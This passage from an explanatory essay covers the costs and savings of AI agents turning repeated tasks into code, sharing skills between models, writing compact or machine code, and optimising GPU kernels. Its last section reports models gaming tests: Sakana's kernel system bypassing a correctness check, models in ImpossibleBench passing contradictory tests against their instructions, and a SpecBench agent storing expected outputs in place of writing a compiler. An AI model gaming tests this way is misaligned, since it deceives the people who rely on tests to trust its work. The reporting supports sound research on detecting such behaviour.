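Because each run of a workflow costs almost nothing, the break-even rule implies that writing one cost about as much as 31 to 50 ordinary runs. Someone who makes such a request once a week would need seven months to a year to recover the money. If 50 such people shared the workflow, it would pay for itself in about a week. This is the best economic argument for sharing workflows, since few people repeat a task often enough to justify writing one for themselves alone.

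Other systems recover the cost of writing a routine much sooner. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026), reusing the routine once was enough to recover it on 67 of 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on 39 with Claude Opus 4.8. Writing a routine can therefore cost less than one ordinary run or as much as fifty runs, depending on the task, the model and how thoroughly the agent tests its work.

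### Failed attempts and changed websites

The simple rule assumes that the agent succeeds in writing the routine and that the routine keeps working. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the first assumption on agents that operate apps and websites through the screen. Three low-cost models tried to write programs for seven types of task, and only 11 of 20 recorded attempts produced a program that passed its checks. With one model, DeepSeek Flash, the median failed attempt used 1.7 million tokens, compared with 259,000 for the median success. This is no doubt partly because the harder tasks took more work and failed more often.

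If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *C* and a failure costs *F*, the expected cost of getting a working program is

*W* = *C* + (1/*p* − 1)*F*.

A finished program may also fail on some runs, and the agent then has to do the task itself. If this happens with probability *q*, the saving per use falls from *c* − *r* to (1 − *q*)*c* − *r*.

Suppose a task costs 100 cents when the agent does it and 1 cent when the program does. Half of all attempts to write the program succeed, at 400 cents each, and half fail, at 1,700 cents each. Once written, the program fails on one run in ten.

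| | If nothing fails | With failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected writing cost | 400 | 400 + 1,700 = 2,100 |
| Saving per use | 100 − 1 = 99 | 90 − 1 = 89 |
| Pays from use number | 5 | 24 |

If the website changes and breaks the program after 20 uses, the program never recovers its cost.

The 11 programs that passed broke even after between 1.4 and 15.5 uses, or between 4.4 and 18.7 counting the three agent runs on which each was based. Both ranges leave out earlier failed attempts. The programs were also more reliable than the agents, succeeding on 178 of 180 matched tasks, compared with 157 for the agents.

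Ming and colleagues then built a system that decides when a program is worth writing. It estimates how often a type of task will recur and keeps total spending within 1.25 times the cost of always using the agent. In simulations that used the order of requests in public logs, it cut token costs by 17% on average. Individual programs saved 94% to 99.9% per run, but most of the potential saving was lost, probably because many tasks didn't recur often enough, some attempts to write programs failed, and the spending limit delayed others.

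### Agora and the agents that agreed on a format

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to messages between agents. They introduced Agora, a set of rules that lets agents replace conversations in English with routines. In their main example, an agent called Alice manages bookings for guided tours of London, and another called Bob provides weather forecasts:

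1. Alice asks Bob in English about the weather on a certain date. Each side pays a model to read and write the messages.
2. After repeating this often enough for the cost to matter, they negotiate a protocol document. This is a plain-text description of a fixed format. Alice will send a place and a date, and Bob will return the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words, such as "rainy".
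3. From then on, Alice labels each request with the document's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its text, and says where to download the document. Any agent can check that it has the right version without a central register.
4. Alice and Bob each write a routine for their own side. An agent that receives few such requests can go on using its model instead.
5. If a routine fails, the two agents go back to English.

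Negotiating the format and writing both routines cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. If running the routines costs almost nothing, they become cheaper overall than English by the third exchange (0.043 ÷ 0.020 = 2.15).

In a larger trial with 100 agents, 85 made requests and 15 offered services such as taxis and restaurant meals. 1,000 requests cost $36.23 with English alone and $7.67 with Agora. The saving per request was still growing at the end of the trial as the agents accumulated protocols.

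The agents shared protocol documents, which anyone can read, and each wrote its own routine, so this isn't evidence that agents benefit from sharing unread code. They used different models and databases, so a routine written for one might not have worked for another. A matching hash proves that two agents have the same document, but not that their routines follow it. If Bob's routine returned 52 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 11 Celsius, the hash would still match, and Alice might read the temperature as 52 Celsius.

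Agora doesn't seem to have caught on. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (August 2025) said that it was at a very early stage and might not be widely accepted. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 agent protocols, including Agora, and concludes that most deliver and format messages well but do little to establish that both sides mean the same thing. For example, two agents can exchange a correctly formatted request for a flight to Springfield while one means Illinois and the other Massachusetts.

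The savings may also be unevenly divided. Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, points out that when two companies' agents negotiate a format, each company pays its own bill. Each therefore has its own break-even point:

messages needed = cost of negotiating ÷ (saving per message − expected cost of repairing errors).

If errors cost one company more than it saves, the format never pays for that company, even if the two together come out ahead.

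Lee had pairs of small models agree on a compact notation and then use it to bargain over a purchase. In the main set of 135 conversations, they agreed on a notation 121 times but reached a deal only 9 times, though no acceptable deal existed in a third of the conversations. Conversations using the notation cost about half as much as those in English, but mainly because they broke down sooner. The notation would have needed 20 to 70 messages to make up for the effort of agreeing on it, more than any of the English conversations contained.

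The models were weak and ran with their reasoning switched off, so the failed bargains are little evidence of how the best current agents would perform. It is more useful to compare how the two schemes were meant to save money. Agora's routines removed model calls, whereas in Lee's experiment a model still had to read and write every message.

### ABCAgent and programs with declared inputs

A routine based on one example may work only for that example. An agent that has just moved a 7:00 alarm might write a program that always looks for an alarm at 7:00. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with ABCAgent, a system they developed at the software company Uniphore.

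ABCAgent separates design from execution. During design, a model writes a program, runs it and revises it. During execution, the program controls what happens and calls a model only for steps that ordinary code can't handle. At the top, the program declares the values that may change from one task to the next. One program solves a school maths problem about remoras, fish that attach themselves to whales. It calculates their combined length as a percentage of the whale's length. In simplified form:

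```python
whale_feet = 10
remoras = 8
remora_inches = 3

print(100 * remoras * remora_inches / 12 / whale_feet)
```

Eight 3-inch remoras measure 2 feet in total, which is 20% of the length of a 10-foot host. The next problem has an 80-foot whale and eight 30-inch remoras. A short model call puts the new numbers into the program instead of repeating the reasoning. The program prints 25, and another short call checks the result.

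Before saving a program, ABCAgent tests it on variants of the task. The model might change the number of remoras from 8 to 7, for instance, and the system rejects the program if its answer doesn't change as it should. Like a property test, this checks a relation between inputs and outputs. On tasks in which a program had to fill in 30 database records, the programs filled in none correctly without the check, and one entered the same values every time. With the check, they filled in 64% correctly.

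Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent with an ordinary agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but didn't store programs. In the last column, a number above 1 means ABCAgent was cheaper.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent's success | ABCAgent's success | Ordinary agent's cost ÷ ABCAgent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (maths problems with changing numbers) | 97.3% | 98.3% | 7.0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 47.4% | 71.9% | 12.9 |
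| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 58.0% | 60.0% | 5.7 |
| Augmented GAIA (variations on GAIA questions) | 59.5% | 57.1% | 1.2 |
| WorkArena-CF (office tasks with repetition or choices) | 58.3% | 64.3% | 1.0 |
| GAIA (varied research questions) | 76.4% | 72.7% | 0.9 |
| WorkArena L1 (single office tasks) | 84.9% | 62.4% | 0.4 |

GSM-Symbolic is nearly ideal for reuse because it consists of 100 problems in 50 versions each. ABCAgent solved 92.6% of them by putting new values into a stored program. GAIA's questions have little in common, so ABCAgent never reused the programs it wrote for them and saved nothing.

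On WorkArena L1, it cost about 2.4 times as much as the ordinary agent and succeeded less often, although with only 31 tasks the gap in success could be partly chance. Most of its failures ended on the wrong web page. In 14 cases, a program ordered something from a catalogue but never reached the confirmation page.

Some savings in the table are less impressive than they look. The customer-service figures leave out the cost of writing the programs, which was recovered after 1.4 passes through the telecom tasks and 2.4 through the airline tasks. The saving on augmented GAIA leaves out the $258 that ABCAgent spent on the original questions, so it is a real saving only for someone who also wanted those answers.

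The telecom result is valuable for reliability as well as cost, because a customer-service task counts as solved in the table only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Access to the past conversations that ABCAgent used to write its program doesn't alone explain the improvement. When Qi and colleagues gave the ordinary agent records of the same conversations in a separate run, its success rate on single attempts rose from 60% to 67%, while ABCAgent reached 79%.

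A program is just as consistent in its mistakes. On the office tasks with repetition, at least 87.5% of the wrong entries were in fields that a program got wrong on 80% or more of the records that needed them. A consistent mistake is easier to find than scattered ones, but an unchecked program can repeat it thousands of times.

### Giving one agent's skills to another

ABCAgent reuses its own programs. Other researchers have tested whether one model can benefit from what another has stored, which they usually call a skill. Some skills are routines, while others are mainly written instructions that a model must read and follow each time.

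*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi et al., 2025) had GPT-4o explore websites, practise small tasks and turn the successful attempts into Python functions. One function identifies a pill on a medical website from its imprint, colour and shape. On WebArena, a set of tasks on five simulated websites, the functions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8% and that of the cheaper GPT-4o mini from 9.2% to 14.1%. A model could still misuse a good function, as when one searched a recipe site for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing.

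These functions had passed automatic tests, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that such tests may show only that a function doesn't fail immediately.

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured cost as well as success on 126 tasks with repeated parts, such as analysing five software projects in the same way. When GPT-5.2 could save and reuse its own skills, its average cost per task fell from $1.77 to $0.43, and it solved 114 tasks instead of 109.

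They then had four models exchange skills on eight hard tasks. With skills written by Claude, all four succeeded on every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens than without skills. With skills written by MiniMax, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher. Claude also saved more with Gemini's skills (69%) than Gemini did (15%). Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model that writes a skill matters more than which model uses it. Eight tasks are too few to settle this, but the result gives agents a reason to be selective about whose code they accept, apart from the risk of malicious code.

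Letting skills call other skills lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79% and more than doubled its average token use. In one case, a skill that looked up dog breeds returned blanks for rare ones, which crashed the skill that called it and then the skill that called that one. Agents that build on one another's routines could run into the same problem on a larger scale.

Other transfers have gone well. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), six models used a library of callable skills that GPT-4o had produced. All six needed 8% to 68% fewer steps, and none became less successful. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, overtook GPT-4o on a set of simulated household tasks.

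Skills usually work best for the model that developed them. *SkillRevise* (2026) took GPT-5.5's skills for 57 tasks it had solved and gave them to four other models. The table shows how many of the tasks each model solved.

| Model | No skills | GPT-5.5's skills | Skills revised for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
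| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

*EvoMoSkill* (2026) found the same pattern with skills written as text. All 18 transfers between models helped, but each model did best with a library trained for it.

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. A strong model may fill in steps that a skill leaves out, while a weak model skips them and can do worse than with no skill at all. Code should have less of this problem, because a function carries out the same steps whichever model calls it. But the experiments with code and with text used different tasks, so they don't test this directly.

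A skill can also lower performance when it is reused for a different purpose. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes PDF-handling skills that agents developed for two jobs, producing summaries for executives and producing data for analysis. Each skill helped in its own job, but using it in the other lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 percentage points. A shared library therefore has to record what each skill is for, as well as what it does.

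### Why the savings don't depend on unreadable code

Qi and colleagues also measured ABCAgent's features separately on 1,000 of the maths problems. These measurements are the clearest evidence of where the savings come from.

| Method | Cost per problem |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 13.6 cents |
| ABCAgent writes a new program each time | 14.1 cents |
| ABCAgent gives the model the stored program but still repeats the writing process | 21.4 cents |
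| ABCAgent puts new values into the stored program where possible | 1.1 cents |

Storing programs lowered the cost only when ABCAgent could skip the writing process, which it did for 96% of these problems. When the model read an old program and still went through the whole writing process, the cost rose by half.

*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* also suggests that the savings come from avoiding model calls. With Sonnet 4.6, turning skills into programs where possible cut the average number of model calls per task from 23.6 to 5.6 and token use by 81%. Where the skills stayed as text, calls only halved and token use fell by 56%. The model rereads everything the agent has gathered so far on each call, so avoiding a call saves much more than the few words the model would have written.

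None of this required machine-oriented code. SkillWeaver's functions and ABCAgent's programs are ordinary Python with descriptive names and comments. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that people can inspect their workflows before running them, and *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to inspect code among the main reasons it is useful to agents. One ABCAgent program was supposed to find the second-longest word on a Boggle board. A comment at the top correctly described the task, but the setting below it selected the longest word. Anyone who read both lines could have found the mistake without running the program.

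Readable code also uses few extra tokens when a routine runs without a model, because the model generates the code only once. In the *Compiled AI* example, a denser notation that halved the 9,600 tokens would have saved another 4,800, less than 1% of the 552,000 that 1,000 direct requests would have used. Code length matters more when a model has to reread the code often, as agents do when they work on a large program.

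## What is saved by giving up readability

Designers of languages for models hope to save tokens by making code shorter, whereas Musk, in his forecast about binaries, promised programs that run faster. These two savings are largely independent. Removing optional spaces from C code doesn't change how fast it runs, and a model can need far more tokens to handle machine code than to handle the source code it came from.

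### Shorter notation for the same program

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *AI Coders Are Among Us*, tried to measure the first saving with SimPy, a version of Python for models. SimPy changes a program's notation but not its meaning. To start a function, Python needs the word `def`, brackets around the inputs, a colon, a new line and an indent. SimPy replaces `def` with a single special token, drops the brackets and the colon, and replaces the new line and indent with another special token. A converter translates between the two languages.

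The saving depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a particular model. SimPy needed 10.4% fewer tokens than Python for the same files with GPT-4's tokenizer, and 34.7% fewer with GPT-2's much older one. But switching from the older tokenizer to the newer one cut the token count of the unchanged Python files by 47%, from 1.33 billion to 0.71 billion. Better tokenizers therefore already provide much of the saving that a special notation could offer.

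Models also had to learn SimPy. TinyLlama, a small model, solved 10.0% of a set of problems at the first attempt when trained on Python. When Sun and colleagues trained it on SimPy instead, it solved 5.9%. It reached 10.1% only after training on all the Python and then all the SimPy. These models were weak even for 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the need for extra training remains a practical obstacle.

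Later projects have looked for shorter ways to write common patterns. *Token Sugar* (2025) collected 799 reversible abbreviations for pieces of Python that models often produce. *ShortCoder* (2026) reports an 18.1% gain in efficiency over earlier methods and criticises SimPy for making code hard for people to read.

A simpler approach is to keep an ordinary programming language and remove its layout. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed indentation, line breaks and optional spaces wherever the language allowed it, then tested ten models on filling in missing pieces of code. Most models did about as well as they had with the layout intact. DeepSeek-V3, for example, succeeded on 79.1% of tasks with the layout and 80.0% without it.

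The code in the prompts shrank by about a quarter, but the models' output shrank by less than 3% because they kept writing code with normal layout. This limited the savings because output cost more than input. At the time, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

A detailed instruction to leave out formatting shortened GPT-4o's output by 27% without reducing its accuracy in Java, C++ or C#, though its accuracy in Python fell. Given the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 also removed necessary spaces, turning `static bool` into `staticbool`, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67% to 11%.

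Pan and colleagues also measured the saving in large samples of real source files, where it was smaller. Removing the layout saved 14.7% of tokens in Java and 13.2% in both C++ and C#, but only 4.0% in Python, whose grammar depends on line breaks and indentation.

People can keep readable code and still get these savings. Pan and colleagues' tool converts a sample in about 76 milliseconds, so a model can work on the compact version while people see the usual one. SimPy also has a converter for this purpose. Both methods keep the names of functions and variables, which matter far more to a reader than the spaces.

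Language designers report much larger savings. The documentation for ilo gives 10 tokens for its tax function and 30 for the Python version, a saving of two thirds. But it lists the ilo line as 20 characters long, when it has 36. The token count also looks too low, because the line contains 28 separate names and symbols, and a tokenizer would have to merge nearly three of them into each token to reach 10. Even an accurate count would cover only one short function, and a compact Python version is almost as short as the ilo line.

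### The cost of an unfamiliar language

These figures cover only the tokens in code, but a company also pays for a model's reasoning and failed attempts. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, counted every token the models wrote. They gave five models 100 programming contest problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and let them run the tests as they worked. OCaml is the least common of the four languages in public code.

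Success rates were similar in most cases, but on the same problems OCaml took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens as Python, depending on the model. Program length explains very little of this difference. The table gives medians for the three open-weight models.

| | Python | OCaml |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the finished program | 190 | 272 |
| All tokens the model wrote | 2,548 | 6,706 |

The finished OCaml program was only 82 tokens longer, but writing it took over 4,000 more tokens, most of them spent fixing mistakes. Gemma, a small model from Google, often had a usable method but couldn't get it to compile, and it sometimes resubmitted a program that had already failed, unchanged. The stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made fewer such mistakes but still used about 30% more tokens in OCaml. On one problem, Sonnet worked in Python for 23 turns before writing any OCaml,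 and the OCaml program immediately passed all 42 tests.

A notation 10% shorter than Python would save 19 tokens on the median program, less than 1% of the 2,548 tokens the model wrote. One extra failed attempt would use more tokens than the notation saved.

But contest problems are short and self-contained. In a large codebase, an agent reads much more code than it writes, so removing 13% of the tokens from every file could be worthwhile. The benefit is still limited, because reading costs less than writing and providers can reuse their processing of text that an agent sends repeatedly.

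A new language takes extra tokens because the model has to be given a manual. *CangjieBench* (2026) measured this for Cangjie, a Huawei language that models have seen little of. A plain request used about 1,000 tokens per task. Adding a 2,146-token grammar summary raised the total to about 3,300, and letting an agent work on the task raised it to between 34,000 and 248,000.

The summary was worth including because it raised the share of tasks for which the model Qwen3-Coder produced working programs from almost none to about a third. On short tasks, however, the measured savings from notation alone are too small to offset the added summary and the extra mistakes.

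### Faster assembly code

Compilers improve code by applying general rules, whereas superoptimisation searches for the fastest program with the same behaviour. AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, did this for assembly code that sorts short lists. It learned by trial and error and wasn't a language model. Its routines were up to 70% faster than the existing code in a standard C++ library on lists of five items, and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. Engineers translated the routines back into C++ before adding them to the library, so the faster code remained readable.

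SuperCoder, a small language model that Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained to improve assembly code, is closer to what Musk described. For each program, the model received the C source and the assembly that GCC had produced at `-O3`, one of the compiler's strongest settings for speed, and then wrote new assembly. The programs came from contests and averaged 130 lines of assembly, compared with at most 15 in earlier collections for this kind of work.

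Wei and colleagues measured

speed-up = running time of GCC's version ÷ running time of the model's version,

and counted any program that was slower or failed a test as 1, because a user could keep GCC's version. SuperCoder's programs passed all their tests in 95% of cases, with an average speed-up of 1.46. Claude Opus 4, which had no special training for the task, passed in 51.5% of cases and averaged 1.43.

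SuperCoder had the higher average speed-up because its code failed less often, but Claude's code was usually faster when it worked. If a share *p* of a model's programs passed, the average speed-up among those programs was 1 + (overall average − 1) ÷ *p*, or about 1.8 for Claude and 1.5 for SuperCoder.

This is good evidence that models can beat a compiler on small programs, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The average includes improvements that a programmer could have made in C by choosing a better method, and a faulty program that passed the tests would count as a success. The C source still described what each program was meant to do, but nobody had a C version of the faster code.

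### Faster GPU kernels

Most recent work of this kind is on GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. Companies run the same kernel on thousands of chips, so even a small improvement can save a lot of money. A common target is FlashAttention, a family of kernels for the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Specialists need months to write a new version for each generation of chips.

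*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier results. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly revise a program, made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster by editing the compiler's intermediate code, a form between source code and machine code that people rarely edit by hand. An agent called AVO later beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%, after trying more than 500 ideas in seven days.

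In November 2026, Oliaro and colleagues reported larger gains from an agent called KernelSeek. Across many test cases, its kernels ran on average 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on one generation of Nvidia chips and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on the next. On cases taken from real use, which are a better guide to what a company would gain, they ran only 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4.

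The agent needed human help to get this far. An earlier agent without a human adviser reached only half the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 62 hours. For KernelSeek, people sent 162 messages, mostly short questions, such as whether the rival kernel was faster on the chip or only in total elapsed time. Oliaro and colleagues found that every large gain followed a question that led the agent to look at another part of the system or reconsider a limit it had reported.

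*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) also found that kernels written with human guidance were faster than those from fully autonomous runs. Its best kernels ran between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the versions in FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models. Differences among the baselines probably account for as much of this range as differences in the agents' work, because a kernel that nobody has tuned is easy to beat.

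*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes how agents used about 1.9 billion tokens to produce a set of kernels. Even at a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $1,900. A company that runs the kernels all day on many chips would recover the money quickly, but a shop that spent as much to sort its products faster almost certainly wouldn't.

KernelSeek's kernels are single files of CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, which a compiler turns into machine code. Few people could follow the source code easily. The agent made the kernels faster by reorganising the work to suit the chip, and it could do that while still writing source code for a compiler.

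### Editing an executable without its source

Until November 2026 there was hardly any direct evidence about models that write a program's bytes themselves. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, then tested whether a model could change a small executable, a file of machine code ready to run. In one type of task, the program used almost the same function as `smaller` to return the smaller of two numbers, and the model had to make it return the larger. On the ARM processors in the study, this takes a one-byte change.

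The study had 100 tasks of 20 types. Each began with a short C program, compiled into a file of about 1.5 kilobytes. The model received the file as a string of ones and zeros, with a request of one or two sentences, and replied with the bits to replace. It had one attempt and no tools. Between five and eight hidden tests then checked that the edited program did what was requested and still did what it had done before.

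Each task had ten versions. A version gave one of five levels of information about the source code, from none to the exact change a programmer would make, and either included or omitted a disassembler listing, which shows the bytes as readable instructions. Each of the six models was run 500 times with the listing and 500 times without, for 6,000 runs in total.

| Model | Solved from bits alone | Solved with listing | Average output tokens, bits alone | Average output tokens, with listing |
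|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 | 498 | 1,363 | 1,058 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 | 490 | 42,985 | 7,240 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 190 | 3,260 | 6,500 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 112 | 20,171 | 12,952 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 | 142 | 54,792 | 42,575 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 | 90 | 30,104 | 26,761 |

DeepSeek's main difficulty was working out which bits formed which instruction. With the readable listing, its success rate rose from 48% to 98%. In one task about smaller and larger numbers, it needed 49,516 tokens to find the answer from the bits and 3,730 with the listing. The listing also cut the average cost of a solved task from 11 cents to just over 1 cent.

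The four weakest models failed most tasks even with the listing. Many of their edits didn't match the file, often because the models copied the bytes of each ARM instruction in the order a disassembler prints them, which is the reverse of their order in the file. They rarely managed to change an instruction when given only the bits. When asked to reverse a test, some instead swapped the two messages that the program printed.

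Claude Opus 5.5 gained little from the listing. It solved 94 of 100 tasks from the bits alone, and all 100 when it could see the current source or an outdated version.

In ten of Claude's 11 failures, a single bit was wrong. Eight of these were in tasks such as changing a program that rejects numbers above 65 so that it also rejects those below 16. A compiler can check both limits at once by subtracting 16 and rejecting any result above 49, as long as the comparison treats the result as a number without a sign. For an input of 10, the subtraction gives −6. Read without a sign, the same 32 bits mean 4,294,967,290, which is above 49, so the program correctly rejects 10. Claude wrote the subtraction but kept the original comparison, which takes account of the sign. Since −6 isn't above 49, the edited program accepted 10.

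Chacón Sartori repeated the requests of this type that gave no source code, and Claude solved only 17 of 60, so the weakness was not just bad luck. A test with a number below 16 catches this mistake, but a reader comparing the bits would have to know that one of them controls whether the comparison is signed.

In about half of the instruction edits that passed the tests, Claude changed fewer bytes than recompiling would have. That is useful for a small patch, but five to eight tests can't show that such an edit is safe for every input.

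### From small edits to whole programs

The executable study is strong evidence that the best models can read and change machine code, but it doesn't show that they can write large binaries or faster ones. Every task changed a single line of the original source, while Chacón Sartori cites earlier research in which the median security fix changed seven lines and the median fix for other bugs changed 16. The files were also easy to edit. Every ARM instruction has four bytes, so replacing one never moves the next, whereas the processors in most servers use instructions of different lengths. Almost all the tasks that added new logic also had unused space where the model could put it.

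Size is another obstacle. Claude's prompts averaged 6,661 tokens for a file of about 1,500 bytes, and the main source file of each test program had only 10 to 15 lines. At that rate, a 10-megabyte program would take more than 40 million tokens to read once, so a tool would have to pick out the relevant part. Machine code therefore takes a lot of tokens for a model that works on a program repeatedly, even if no person needs to read it.

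Earlier models were poor at producing assembly for complete functions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, used models in place of a compiler on 20 short numerical programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four they compared, succeeded on 28% of attempts for ordinary PC and server processors and 35% for ARM. Claude Opus 5.5 would very probably do much better, but a model that only matched the compiler on such programs would repeat what the compiler already does at almost no cost. For Musk's forecast to come true, models must beat compilers on whole programs by enough to justify the cost of the tokens, and none of these experiments tests that.

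Some researchers use models to convert whole binaries without having the model write each one. *No More Translation at Runtime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates programs for PC processors into programs for ARM without their source code. The system splits the assembly into short pieces, a model translates each piece, and a checker applies translation validation to it. The system turns translations into general rules that it can reuse for other programs. The translated programs ran nearly as fast as programs compiled directly for ARM.

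This is much like Costa's prediction that an AI system good at compiling would write a compiler and then use it. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also think the most promising direction is systems that combine models with conventional compiler techniques.

Agents sometimes reach the same solution without being told. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents 80 problems in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with only eight symbols and no names. The two strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 problems this way, and GPT-5.4 solved 79. When they had to write Brainfuck directly, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 and GPT-5.4 solved 29.

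On one problem, Claude first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python it could name each memory cell and reuse arithmetic code, while in Brainfuck it had to track every position itself. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python. These agents did better in a language with names and functions, even though no person would read the code.

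## How often tests and AI reviewers pass faulty code

Most studies of shorter and faster code count a program as correct if it passes its tests. People who no longer read code also rely on tests, often with an AI reviewer as a second check. Tests and AI reviewers both miss some faulty code, and they may miss more when the code was written by an AI system trained to pass tests.

### What 3,000 passed tests show

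Suppose a program gives a wrong result for a share *p* of its inputs. If someone tests it on *n* inputs drawn at random, the probability that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually look for the *p* that makes this probability 5%:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
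3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 uses. A shop with 20,000 orders a day could still get 20 of them wrong. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests, each with a correct answer to compare against.

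The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. The faulty delivery rule charges for delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros. If a tester draws totals at random, to the cent, up to 1,000 euros, one total in 100,000 exposes the fault, and 3,000 tests have about a 3% chance of including it. But real customers often add something to their basket to qualify for free delivery. If 2% of real orders come to exactly 50 euros, the program fails 20 times as often as the limit allows. Attackers are a worse case because they search for inputs that fail.

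The calculation also assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests. An agent that stored the answers to all 3,000 tests would pass them whatever its program did with other inputs. Drawing fresh tests for each attempt doesn't fully solve this, because a faulty program can still pass by chance. If an agent submits 20 different programs that each fail on one input in 1,000, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

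### Programs that pass the tests and miss their purpose

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its code passes a set of tests. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that models trained this way can find unintended solutions that still earn a high reward, known as reward hacking. A similar problem can arise after training when an agent revises a program until the tests pass.

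In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could write GPU kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a common toolkit for AI programs. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had bypassed the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this and apologised, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Its chief executive, David Ha, then put the gain closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

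The system kept the kernels that scored highest, and a kernel that skips the work will usually outscore one that does it well, so cheating required no intent. In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark with more varied test conditions (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). *Kernel Contracts* (2026) draws on their work for examples of kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times that passed an earlier benchmark but failed on untested inputs of the same kind.

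*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how readily models pass tests by violating the specification. It changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, with a test that expects 7 not to be prime. The instructions told the model to follow the specification and report any faulty test, so a model could pass only by disobeying them. When one expected result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real bug reports and 2.9% of those based on contest problems. When two tests for a bug report contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%.

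These rates overstate how often this happens in ordinary work, where tests seldom contradict the specification. Repairing an inconsistent test and disclosing the repair may also be an attempt to help. But the study shows that 2025 models often broke an explicit instruction in order to pass the tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, avoided contradictory tests. In May 2026 they reported results on 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. The specification covered everything in both sets. Zhao and colleagues then calculated

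gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models. They passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but the gaps were often large and tended to grow with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

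In one extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. This version passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program kept the version with the higher score on the visible tests.

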